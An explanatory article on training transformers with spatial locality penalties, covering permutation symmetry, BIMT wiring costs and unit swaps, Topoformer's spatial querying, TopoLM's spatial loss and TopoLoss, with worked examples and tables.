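# Training transformers with spatial locality penalties: topographic neuron layouts, their use for interpretability, and their cost

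## Why a neuron's position means nothing in an ordinary transformer

Topographic training gives each unit in a neural network a position, usually on a two-dimensional grid, and adds a term to the training objective that depends on those positions. The aim is to place units with related functions near each other, as neurons are in much of the cerebral cortex. Researchers first tried this on image models, and more recently several groups have applied it to transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. Some of them want a better model of the brain's language areas, and some hope a visible layout will make a network easier to understand. The methods fall into two families. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) penalised long connections, while *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) and *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) rewarded similarity between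 neighbouring units.

An ordinary transformer has no layout of this kind. Its units have index numbers, but because of how the transformer's parts are connected, unit 17 is no closer to unit 18 than to unit 2,000 in any way that affects what the model computes.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and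 all the layer outputs so far. A last linear step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Three of them compute a query, a key and a value from a token's residual vector x:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

The head takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token, rescales the results to sum to one, and uses them as weights to average those tokens' values. The fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, turns that average back into a vector the size of the residual stream. Vectors inside a head often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

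The MLP layer handles each token separately:

MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ produces a list of numbers typically four times as long as the residual vector. The function φ then acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ maps the result back to the length of the residual vector.

A unit is one number in a layer's activation vector. In the MLP layer, the hidden units are the entries of φ(W₁x + b₁), which people usually call the "neurons" of a transformer. In attention, a unit can be one coordinate of a query, key or value. A unit can also be one coordinate of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, or of the stream itself. Topographic studies differ in which units they put on a grid. Rathi and colleagues use the outputs of both attention and MLP layers, while Deb and colleagues use the hidden units of the MLP in their language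 models.

### Swapping two neurons

Suppose an MLP has one input, one output and two hidden ReLU units. Unit A has incoming weight 2, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3. Unit B has incoming weight 1, bias 1 and outgoing weight −1. For the input x = 3, unit A has activation 6 and unit B has activation 4, so the output is 3 × 6 − 1 × 4 = 14. If the two units swap positions, each keeping its own weights and bias, the list of activations changes from (6, 4) to (4, 6). The output is still 14, and the swap doesn't change it for any other input either, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter.

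The same holds for any number of hidden units. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replacing W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves the layer's output unchanged. Since φ is applied to every entry in the same way, reordering before φ has the same effect as reordering after it, and the Pᵀ in the second matrix then undoes the P. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the hidden units in each of a transformer's MLP layers can be reordered independently of those in the others.

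Attention allows even more freedom. The scores depend on queries and keys only through their dot products, so one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, which makes the new coordinates mixtures of the old ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same freedom between values and output projection, and notes that the order of the heads is irrelevant too. Queries and keys have less freedom in the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations of the query and key space still available in these models are those within each pair. The pairs cannot trade places because they turn at different rates, so the index of a query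 coordinate does have a fixed meaning, in that it determines the rate at which the coordinate's pair turns.

Elhage and colleagues argue that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in many recent models, limits this because it rescales each vector and then multiplies every coordinate by its own learned gain. If those gains are kept as separate parameters, then in general only reorderings with optional sign flips leave behaviour unchanged, according to Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. Sweeney applied random permitted transformations to seven pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their output scores changed by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which the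 symmetry does not permit, changed them by 105.8. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, but the claim is close to arithmetic and anyone with the models can check it. Sweeney concludes that the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed until someone fixes a coordinate system.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, documents that single coordinates of the residual stream are somewhat special in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, which normalises the updates dimension by dimension. That could explain why the coordinate axes differ from random directions, but it gives no reason for the axes to be in any particular order, since Adam applies the same rule to all of them.

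### What a spatial penalty changes

Training minimises a task loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. This loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs, so it is the same for every order of the hidden units. Developers often add a regulariser, a term that keeps weights small, usually the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). Neither sum depends on the order of the units. The initial weights of all hidden units in a layer normally come from the same random distribution, so every order is equally likely at the start. Training is therefore as likely to end in one order as in any other.

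Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are so much less modular than brains. A spatial penalty, a term in the training loss that depends on the units' assigned positions, removes the symmetry. Suppose the two hidden units in the example occupy two slots, one near the input and output and one further away. Each connection to the near slot has length 1, and each connection to the far slot has length 2. The penalty here is the sum over connections of length times absolute weight. A's weights add up to 5 in absolute value and B's to 2, so the penalty is smaller when A is in the near slot.

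| Quantity | A near, B far | B near, A far |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 15 | 15 |
| Wiring cost | 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 2 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 12 |

The two networks differ only in the last row. Adding the wiring cost to the loss makes the left-hand arrangement better, and a neuron's position starts to carry information about its function. A penalty on dissimilar neighbours uses a different formula, but its value also depends on the order of the neurons.

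Some symmetry remains if a penalty depends only on the distances between units on a square sheet (the grid on which a model's units sit), because rotating the sheet by 90 degrees or mirroring it does not change the penalty. The penalty therefore gives meaning only to the units' positions relative to each other. Two training runs may both produce a cluster for verbs, but there is no reason for it to be in the same corner.

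Permutation symmetry also affects comparisons between networks and brains. A common method is to measure how similar a network's responses are for each pair of inputs, then compare the resulting matrix with one from brain recordings. Reordering the neurons leaves this matrix unchanged (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*), so a network could match the brain perfectly on this measure with its units in any order. Claims about brain-like layout therefore need a measure that takes positions into account.

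### Why brains have maps

A neuron in the brain sends its signals along a fibre called an axon. Longer axons use more energy, take up more volume and delay the signal more, so placing neurons that exchange many signals close together reduces all three. Over a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that neurons follow laws that conserve wire, conduction time and brain volume, as *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* recounts. White matter, the tissue through which the long axons run, makes up about half of the human brain's volume, according to *Axons* in *eLife*. Levy and Calvert (2021) report that communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex. Researchers disagree about how far the brain minimises its wiring. Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*,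 reject the popular view that the cortex strictly minimises axon length, and argue that it trades length off against delay. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* cites indications that short wiring alone cannot explain the connections of the macaque cortex or of the worm *C. elegans*.

The best-known possible result of such pressures is the orientation map in the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. In cats and primates, neurons with the same preferred angle form columns 0.2 to 0.7 mm across, as *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* describes. The preferred angle changes smoothly along the surface and runs through all orientations around certain points, a pattern that neuroscientists call a pinwheel. The inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, contains face patches,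 which are clusters of neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects.

Visual neurons in rodents also prefer particular angles. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their arrangement as "salt-and-pepper", with no large-scale order and only a weak tendency for neighbouring neurons to prefer similar angles. So a brain can have neurons tuned to orientation without having an orientation map. Transformers can evidently also have tuned units without a map, since they work with their units in random order.

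### The vision models that came first

The transformer methods descend from models of the visual cortex. Researchers used self-organising maps, an older technique for arranging data on a grid, to rearrange the units of already trained networks, which leaves the representations unchanged. The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Margalit and colleagues extended to all layers in 2024, adds a loss term during training that favours correlated responses in nearby units. The interactive topographic network of Blauch and colleagues (2022) models the inferior temporal cortex with constraints that depend on the distance between units. The All-TNNs of Lu and colleagues (2023) are topographic in every layer, with smooth orientation maps in the early layers and category-selective regions in the late ones. Rathi and colleagues place their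 language model in the TDANN family.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, how it computes its answers. One obstacle is superposition, in which a model can store more features than it has units, so that single units respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards superposition with a 50-layer transformer. Halfway up, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, and all of them have to communicate through it. Superposition is a particular problem for topographic methods because they give each unit only one position, while a unit that responds to both legal terms and French verbs belongs near two different groups of units.

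The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one recognisable meaning per feature. This leaves the original model unchanged, whereas topographic training produces a different model.

Both approaches describe what units or features respond to, but a response does not prove that the model uses the unit. Ablation tests this by switching units off and checking what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying a few activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, those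 activations carry the information that determines the answer.

### Two questions

To help someone understand or audit a model, a topographic map would have to lead them to the units responsible for some behaviour, preferably faster or more reliably than the tools that work on ordinary models. Auditing here means checking a model for knowledge or behaviour that its developers did not intend or did not disclose. An attractive picture of clusters is not enough to show that the map helps with either task.

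Any performance loss from a topographic layout is best measured against a non-topographic control, a model trained in the same way but without the spatial penalty or constraint. Permutation symmetry gives some reason to hope the loss is small, because reordering a trained network's hidden units does not change its performance. One of the n! possible orders of n hidden units has the lowest spatial penalty. Reducing the penalty further requires different weights, and the penalty can then conflict with the task.

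## Methods that penalise or remove long connections

A brain needs more material and energy for long connections than for short ones, but ordinary neural network training does not penalise length. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu and colleagues published in May 2023, adds a penalty to the training loss for each connection, in proportion to its length. In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) kept the usual loss and removed some of the long connections in the attention layer. They first presented the design at a workshop in 2024.

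The idea of a connection cost is older than either method. Liu and colleagues trace it to work from 2013 onwards in which Clune and others trained tiny networks with evolutionary algorithms. Liu and colleagues claim to be the first to combine it with gradient descent for interpretability.

### The wiring cost in BIMT

BIMT draws a network as a stack of rows. The units of one layer form a horizontal row of width A with equal spacing, and consecutive rows lie a distance y* apart. Unit j in layer i, which has n units, therefore has the coordinates

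(x, y) = (A·j/n, i·y*)

The length d of a connection is the distance between the two units it joins. Liu and colleagues use the L1 or city-block distance, which is the horizontal offset plus y*, but a straight-line distance would also work. (The formula in their preprint multiplies the offset by A a second time. The journal version drops the extra factor.) The wiring cost and the total loss are then

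wiring cost = Σ d·|w|

total loss = task loss + λ·(wiring cost + bias cost)

The first sum runs over all connections in the network, and w is a connection's weight. The bias cost treats each bias as a connection of length y*. λ scales the whole penalty relative to the task loss. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularisation, which makes a network sparse but does not depend on the order of its units. A network trained with A = 0 is therefore the right baseline for measuring what the layout adds beyond sparsity.

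The penalty pulls each non-zero weight towards zero with a force of λ·d, the size of the penalty's derivative. Once training has settled, a weight can stay away from zero only if the task loss pulls equally hard the other way, so a long connection has to be more useful than a short one to survive. The gap between the rows, y*, strongly affects how much more useful it must be. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, lengths run from 0.1 to about 2.1, and the pull on the longest connections is about 21 times as strong as on the straight ones. With y* = 0.5, the ratio is only about 5.

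Liu and colleagues change λ during training. In the three experiments below, they set A = 2 and allow units to swap positions every 200 steps, considering k units per layer for a swap.

| Task | y* | k | λ | Steps at each λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting symbolic formulas | 0.1 | 6 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.001 | 5,000, 10,000, 5,000 |
| Modular addition | 0.5 | 30 | 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 5,000, 10,000, 5,000 |
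| Small transformer | 0.5 | 30 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 | 10,000 each |

The weak first phase presumably lets the network fit the data before the penalty thins out its connections, and a weak last phase lets the surviving weights recover from the shrinkage. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, settled on a similar schedule when they adapted BIMT to reinforcement learning, where a network learns which actions bring rewards. Of the schedules they compared, they preferred one that starts without a penalty and phases it in between 20% and 30% of the way through training. Later they deleted the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty, which improved performance and left the modules as separate as before.

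Soligo and colleagues also changed the formula from an L1 penalty to the logarithm of one plus each connection's weighted length. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2, so it doesn't favour having fewer connections. With the logarithm, ignoring distance, two weights of 1 give a penalty of 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39, while one weight of 2 gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. They also subtract 0.95 from every length. Their lengths run from 1 to about 1.41, so without the subtraction a long connection would be penalised hardly more than a straight one, and with it the ratio is about nine to one. When they subtracted 1 instead, straight connections had no penalty and the trained networks had many of them.

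### Swapping units

Gradient descent changes weights, but it cannot move a unit to another slot. Suppose y* = 0.5 and a hidden unit P receives a connection of weight 0.4 from an input unit. If P is directly above the input, the connection's length is 0.5 and its penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If P is 1.5 to the side, the length is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 and the penalty is 0.8. Suppose P is in the distant slot and an unused unit, Q, is in the slot above the input. Swapping them reduces this connection's penalty by 0.6 and, like any reordering of hidden units, leaves the task loss unchanged.

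To get the same result by gradient descent, Q would have to learn P's function while P unlearned it. This is hard to start because Q's incoming and outgoing weights are close to zero. The task gradient for an incoming weight contains the outgoing weight as a factor, and the gradient for the outgoing weight contains Q's activation, which is also close to zero. The task gradients for Q's weights are therefore almost zero, and the penalty keeps those weights small. Even if Q did begin to take over, the penalty would rise before it fell. While both units had the 0.4 incoming weight and shared the output, the penalty on the incoming connections would be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is higher than before or after. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), who applied BIMT to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains*, describe the general case, in which a network that already performs well with long connections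 would keep them if there were no swaps.

BIMT therefore interrupts gradient descent every S steps and does the following in each layer:

1. Give each unit an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the k units with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, calculate what the wiring cost would be if it traded places with each other unit in the layer.
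4. Carry out the trade that lowers the cost most, if there is one that lowers it at all.

The calculation has to include all connections of both units. If Q had a weight of 0.05 from the same input, the swap would lengthen that connection from 0.5 to 2.0 and add 0.075 to the cost, leaving a net saving of 0.525. By default, input and output units can be swapped too, so the swaps can reorder the network's inputs. Liu and colleagues turn this off for image pixels, whose positions already have meaning.

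The method considers only the top k units because trying every possible order would take far too long. In a layer of n units, this leaves about n × k candidate swaps per round. That number is small in a network with a few dozen units per layer. With k = 30 and a hidden layer of 16,384 units, an ordinary size in a language model, it is about 490,000, and k would probably have to grow with the layer. In the published reviews of the journal article by Liu and colleagues, one referee doubted that the layout and swapping procedure would scale to larger networks. The authors shared this concern and suggested that larger networks may need some form of hierarchy on top of modules.

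A second limitation would remain even with unlimited computing power. BIMT swaps units in only one layer at a time, so it cannot repair what Liu and colleagues call global topological problems. For example, a chain of units across three layers may sit on the right although it would fit better on the left. Moving the middle unit alone stretches its connections to the other two, so BIMT rejects the swap, even though moving all three together would lower the penalty.

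Liu and colleagues concluded that the distance penalty and the swaps work best together, but they judged this mostly by eye on one regression problem. Soligo and colleagues measured the two separately, in networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Both distance weighting and swapping increased the isolation of modules, which is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. The benefit shrank as the penalty got stronger, which they explain by arguing that strong enough pressure for sparsity produces separate pathways anyway. They also checked whether modules found from the weights matched groups of units with correlated activity. Distance weighting improved this match, but swapping did not. So in these networks swapping mainly helped to keep useful connections that had started out long. The full procedure took 17% more training time, mostly to compute the penalty rather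 than to make the swaps, but this is weak evidence of the overhead in layers hundreds of times as wide.

One could also let the units move continuously. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn their neurons' positions during training, and adds a distance-weighted L1 penalty that acts only on the weights, not the positions. Since the distances keep changing, the method divides them by their mean so that the overall strength of the penalty doesn't change when the network spreads out or contracts.

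### Applying BIMT to a transformer

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the method from plain multilayer networks to transformers. They treat any matrix of trainable parameters that multiplies a vector as a linear layer, and apply the same wiring penalty to each. These layers are both MLP matrices, the query, key and value matrices, the output projection, and the matrices that map inputs to residual vectors and residual vectors to outputs. The dot product between queries and keys has no trainable parameters, so it is not penalised. BIMT measures distances between units, not between positions in the text, so attending to a distant word adds no penalty.

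Swapping is harder to transfer to transformers because a swap must leave the model's function unchanged. The hidden units of an MLP can be swapped freely, as in a plain network. In attention, a unit can be swapped only with another unit in the same head, because each head computes its own dot products and averages. Two whole heads in the same layer can also be swapped. Rotary position embeddings restrict swaps further, since the query and key coordinates must stay in place and only the value coordinates within a head can be swapped.

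The residual stream is the part of a transformer that most restricts reordering. Each layer adds its output to the stream coordinate by coordinate, so all layers must share one order for the residual coordinates. If one layer moved coordinate 5 to slot 20 and the others did not, the sum would mix unrelated quantities. In the two-layer, single-head transformer that Liu and colleagues trained, moving one residual coordinate affects 14 matrices: six in each block, one at the input and one at the output. In a model of 32 such blocks it would affect 194. A position that shortens the connections in one block may lengthen them in another, so the best order is a compromise. Each layer of a plain network can have its own order, so a transformer will probably keep more long connections than a plain network at the same λ. The shared order does help somebody reading the diagram, because a residual coordinate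 stays in the same column from the first block to the last.

Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm, which rescales each residual vector to a standard size, because it works against sparsity. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream shrinks by the same factor, a LayerNorm before the next layer undoes the change, so the penalty can fall without any connections disappearing. Leaving LayerNorm out worked in their transformer, which has two layers and a 32-dimensional residual stream and learns to continue a simple linear relation from one example. Large language models generally need some normalisation to train stably, and Liu and colleagues left a principled way of combining it with BIMT to future work.

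### Topoformer: pooled queries and local outputs

In the Topoformer, Binhuraib and colleagues arrange the queries, keys, values and outputs of each attention layer on square sheets and add two operations to attention that depend on the units' positions. The method does not penalise long connections or swap neurons. Each sheet in their small model is a 20 × 20 grid of units. The MLP layers are the same as in an ordinary transformer.

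The first operation, spatial querying, changes how the model compares a query with a key. Ordinary attention computes the score qkᵀ, which multiplies each query unit by the key unit with the same index and adds up the products. Spatial querying replaces this with

score = q M kᵀ

where M is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. The entry for query unit u and key unit v is 1 if u lies within a circle around v's position, and 0 otherwise. Each key unit therefore meets the sum of a small neighbourhood of query units. Over a whole text, QKᵀ becomes QMKᵀ, and the usual rescaling and softmax follow.

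A 3 × 3 sheet can show the effect. In this example, the circle around each unit contains the unit itself and its direct neighbours above, below, left and right. The only active query unit is in the top left corner and has value 2, and a key has a single active unit with value 3.

| Position of the active key unit | Ordinary score qkᵀ | Score with pooling qMkᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (same position) | 6 | 6 |
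| Top middle (neighbour) | 0 | 6 |
| Bottom right (far away) | 0 | 0 |

With pooling, a query unit can also match key units near its counterpart. This changes what the model learns. In ordinary attention, the top-left query unit influences the training of only one key unit, its counterpart. With M, it sends the same gradient to the top-left key unit and to that unit's neighbours to the right and below. Key units that lie close together therefore receive similar updates throughout training, and so do query units, since their gradients come from pools of keys. As a result, smooth maps can form without a loss term that rewards smoothness.

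M on its own does not rule out any attention pattern in this example. The sheet has nine units, so M is a 9 × 9 matrix, and it has an inverse. A model could therefore in principle learn queries that cancel the pooling exactly and then attend like an ordinary single-head model. Such queries would need a precise pattern of opposite signs in neighbouring units, which is difficult to learn from random weights, so spatial querying is better described as a strong bias in training than as a ban. In practice, larger pooling circles reduced accuracy. Binhuraib and colleagues trained one-layer models to classify film reviews with circles of various sizes, and accuracy fell almost linearly as the circle grew (R² = 0.86). They attribute this to information lost in local averaging. Larger circles also produced weaker maps.

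Spatial querying organises only the queries and keys. The second operation, spatial reweighting, applies to the values and the layer's output. It replaces the output projection W_O, which normally connects every value unit to every output unit, with a matrix that connects each output unit only to value units inside a circle around its own position. Two parameters, r_SQ and r_SR, set the size of the circles for the two operations. The paper defines them in one place as the fraction of the sheet's units inside the circle and in another as the radius. If r_SR is a fraction, a value of 0.1 gives each output unit on the 20 × 20 sheet at most 40 incoming connections instead of 400. Varying r_SR had no measurable effect on accuracy.

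In preliminary experiments, local connections were not enough by themselves. The initial weights also had to be large and positive, so Binhuraib and colleagues multiply the usual random initial weights by ten and take their absolute values. Positive weights make neighbouring outputs correlate positively when they share inputs. For example, suppose a, b and c are independent values with equal variance. The outputs a + b and b + c have a correlation of 0.5 because they share b. If b has a negative sign in one of them, the correlation is −0.5. With random signs, these cases cancel on average, and neighbours are no more alike than distant units. Binhuraib and colleagues compare the positive weights to the excitatory neurons that carry most signals between areas of the cortex.

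Each attention layer in the Topoformer has only one head. With several heads, each would have its own queries and keys, and the two operations would not put the heads in a meaningful order. Much of the organisation could then lie in how the heads divide the work, which a map cannot show. Transformers nearly always have many heads, so a fair control needs to be given a single head too. Binhuraib and colleagues trained such a control for their larger model, a 16-layer version of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words.

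### A price or a ban

BIMT penalises connections but leaves them all available, and the results in *Growing Brains* show why that can matter. The hidden units of its recurrent network sit on a 20 × 20 sheet with sides of length 1. All weights carry an ordinary L1 penalty, and connections between hidden units carry a further penalty proportional to distance. After training, the weights fell off quickly with distance, much as they do in networks where a fixed mask allows only local connections. But a second group of fairly strong connections remained at distances around 0.6, which *Growing Brains* tentatively attributes to links between modules. A mask would have removed these links, and the network would have had to relay the information through intermediate units or work without it.

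A penalty does not guarantee that any particular long connection will be removed. A long connection survives if it is useful enough, so distance alone is not evidence that two units do not interact, and readers of the layout also have to check the weights. The outcome also depends on the penalty's strength, λ. If λ is too low, the modules do not separate. Soligo and colleagues kept raising it after the modules had fully separated, and beyond a certain value both the network's sparsity and its task performance collapsed.

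The Topoformer has no connections between distant units in its output projection, and training cannot add them. That matrix therefore needs no penalty tuning and no check for leftover long weights. However, the query, key and value matrices and both MLP matrices remain fully connected, so units at opposite corners of the sheet can still influence each other within a single block. BIMT penalises long connections in all of these matrices, so it covers more of the model than the Topoformer's restriction does, but it does not rule out any connection.

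A soft penalty could also be added to an already trained model. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of fine-tuning large language models with BIMT, although the shared residual order and the conflict with LayerNorm would both make this difficult. The Topoformer's modifications change what the attention layer computes, so in practice a model has to be trained with them from the start.

Neither BIMT nor the Topoformer measures how similarly neighbouring units respond. In BIMT, units in the same layer are not connected to each other, and two of them end up side by side because they connect to the same units in the layers above and below. In the Topoformer, neighbours respond similarly because their pools and inputs overlap. Short connections alone do not ensure this similarity, since the method also needs large positive starting weights.

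## Methods that reward similarity between neighbouring units

TopoLM, TopoLoss and Topo-Omni add a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between neighbouring units. They keep all connections and penalise long ones no more than short ones. TopoLM and Topo-Omni compare the activations of nearby units, while TopoLoss compares their incoming weights.

### TopoLM's spatial loss

TopoLM is a language model with 12 transformer blocks, similar to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Rathi and colleagues trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Its units are the coordinates of the vectors that the attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream. These vectors have 784 coordinates, instead of the 768 in the smallest GPT-2, so that the units exactly fill a 28 × 28 grid. Each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers has its own grid.

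TopoLM gives no positions to the hidden units inside the MLP, so its maps don't show what most researchers call the neurons of a transformer. The attention sheets show the layer's output after all 16 heads are combined. This lets TopoLM use many heads, unlike the Topoformer, but the maps can't show what each head contributed.

For each pair of units on a sheet, the training program calculates how strongly their activations correlate over the current batch of text. Let r be the list of these correlations, and let d be the list of inverse distances (one divided by the distance) for the same pairs. The spatial loss of the sheet is

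SL = (1 − corr(r, d)) / 2

where corr is the correlation between the two lists. The loss is 0 if similarity between units rises exactly in line with their closeness, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if the relation is exactly reversed.

Suppose three units sit in a row with a spacing of 1. Each adjacent pair has a correlation of 0.8, but the two outer units have a correlation of only 0.2.

| Quantity | Order 1-2-3 | Order 1-3-2 |
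|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance of units 1 and 2 (correlation 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inverse distance of units 2 and 3 (correlation 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse distance of units 1 and 3 (correlation 0.2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| corr(r, d) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Spatial loss | 0 | 0.75 |

In the order 1-3-2, the two least similar units are neighbours, and two similar units are at opposite ends. TopoLM does not swap units' positions, so unit 3 stays in the middle, and training can lower the penalty only by changing the weights. If unit 3 comes to have a correlation of 0.8 with both neighbours and the correlation between units 1 and 2 falls to 0.2, the penalty is 0. Units 2 and 3 have then exchanged functions without moving. This is easier early in training, when the units have not yet specialised, and TopoLM applies its penalty from the start.

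The loss depends only on how the correlations compare with one another. Correlations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 in the order 1-2-3 would also give a loss of 0, although these neighbours have little in common. A low spatial loss therefore doesn't prove that neighbours are strongly alike, so researchers have to measure their similarity separately. The loss also favours placing two units with exactly opposite activations far apart, because their correlation is −1, even though they carry the same information.

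Some sets of units have no good order. If three units are completely uncorrelated, every order is equally bad, and only changing what the units compute can lower the loss. The grid adds a further restriction because each unit has at most eight direct neighbours, so a unit that correlates equally with ten mutually unrelated units can't be next to all of them. Besides reordering units that would have existed anyway, the loss therefore pushes the model towards representations that fit on a flat surface.

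### Neighbourhoods, weight and shuffled positions

A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. For each batch, Rathi and colleagues pick five random neighbourhoods per sheet and average their losses, rather than using every pair. A neighbourhood contains the units within 5 rows and 5 columns of a chosen unit, so it is a square of at most 11 × 11 = 121 units, with 7,260 pairs. Five neighbourhoods cover at most 36,300 pairs, or about 12% of the total. They found that the size and number of neighbourhoods had little effect on task performance or on the resulting maps.

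The loss is computed on sampled neighbourhoods, so it does not depend on the similarity of units more than 10 steps apart, which never share a neighbourhood. A model can therefore form verb clusters in two different corners of a TopoLM sheet without penalty. Finding one verb cluster does not mean that it is the only one.

The complete training loss is

total loss = task loss + 2.5 · (sum of SL over all 24 sheets)

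Rathi and colleagues chose the penalty weight of 2.5 after an extensive search. Lower weights did not produce adequate maps, and higher ones harmed both task performance and the representations. At 2.5, the model satisfied the penalty almost completely. The spatial losses of all sheets totalled 0.108 at the end of training, out of a maximum of 24. The researchers kept the penalty at the same weight when they later fine-tuned the model for specific tasks.

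Each sheet has its own random assignment of units to grid positions. Coordinate 5 of the residual stream might be near the top left on one layer's sheet and near the bottom right on the next. If each coordinate had the same position on every sheet, the model could form one smooth pattern in an early layer and use the residual stream to repeat it in all later layers. Rathi and colleagues trained such a model for comparison, and the same pattern of verb and noun clusters appeared throughout the network. With shuffling, a pattern that is smooth on one sheet looks random on the next, so each layer has to learn its own map.

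TopoLM's shuffling of unit positions between layers makes the network harder to read as a whole. The result is 24 unrelated maps, so a reader can't tell from a cluster's position on one map where its output goes on the next. In BIMT's diagrams, by contrast, a residual coordinate stays in the same column from the first block to the last. Rathi and colleagues list the lack of a continuous sheet as a limitation of TopoLM as a model of the brain.

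### TopoLoss: comparing weights with a blurred copy

Deb and colleagues apply their penalty, TopoLoss, to a weight matrix. The first matrix of an MLP layer, for example, has one row of incoming weights for each hidden unit. TopoLoss arranges the hidden units on a rectangle that is as close to a square as possible and stacks each unit's incoming weights behind its position. GPT-Neo-125M, an open language model, has 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units per MLP layer, so the rectangle measures 48 × 64 units, with 768 weights behind each unit.

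Every slice through this stack is a 48 × 64 picture. It contains the weights from one input to all hidden units. TopoLoss does the following with each slice:

1. Shrink the picture by a factor of 3 in both directions, then enlarge it to its original size. This blurs it.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original and the blurred picture, which is 1 if they differ only in overall scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.
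3. Average the result over all slices and multiply it by −1.

Training adds this loss, times a strength τ, to the task loss. Blurring barely changes a picture in which neighbouring weights are similar, so the cosine similarity between the original and blurred pictures is high and the loss is low. For example, one input might connect to four hidden units in a row, and blurring might replace the first two weights with their average and the last two with theirs. The weights (2, 2, 0, 0) stay the same, so the cosine similarity is 1. The weights (2, 0, 2, 0) become (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71.

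Deb and colleagues took the idea from synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain grows too many connections and then removes those it does not need. They regard the fine detail that blurring removes as noise. The comparison with pruning is loose, because TopoLoss does not delete any weights.

TopoLoss is computed from weights alone, so it needs no activations and does not depend on the text in the current batch. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias respond identically to every input, but units with different weights can also respond identically. Suppose two residual coordinates always have the same value, and unit A reads only the first while unit B reads only the second, with the same weight and bias. A and B always have the same activation, so TopoLM's loss would treat them as perfectly similar, but their weight vectors do not overlap, so TopoLoss does not favour placing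 them together. A TopoLoss map can therefore miss similarities that exist only because of regularities in the data. TopoLM's loss can detect those similarities, but its map depends on the training text, and neighbours might respond differently to unusual inputs.

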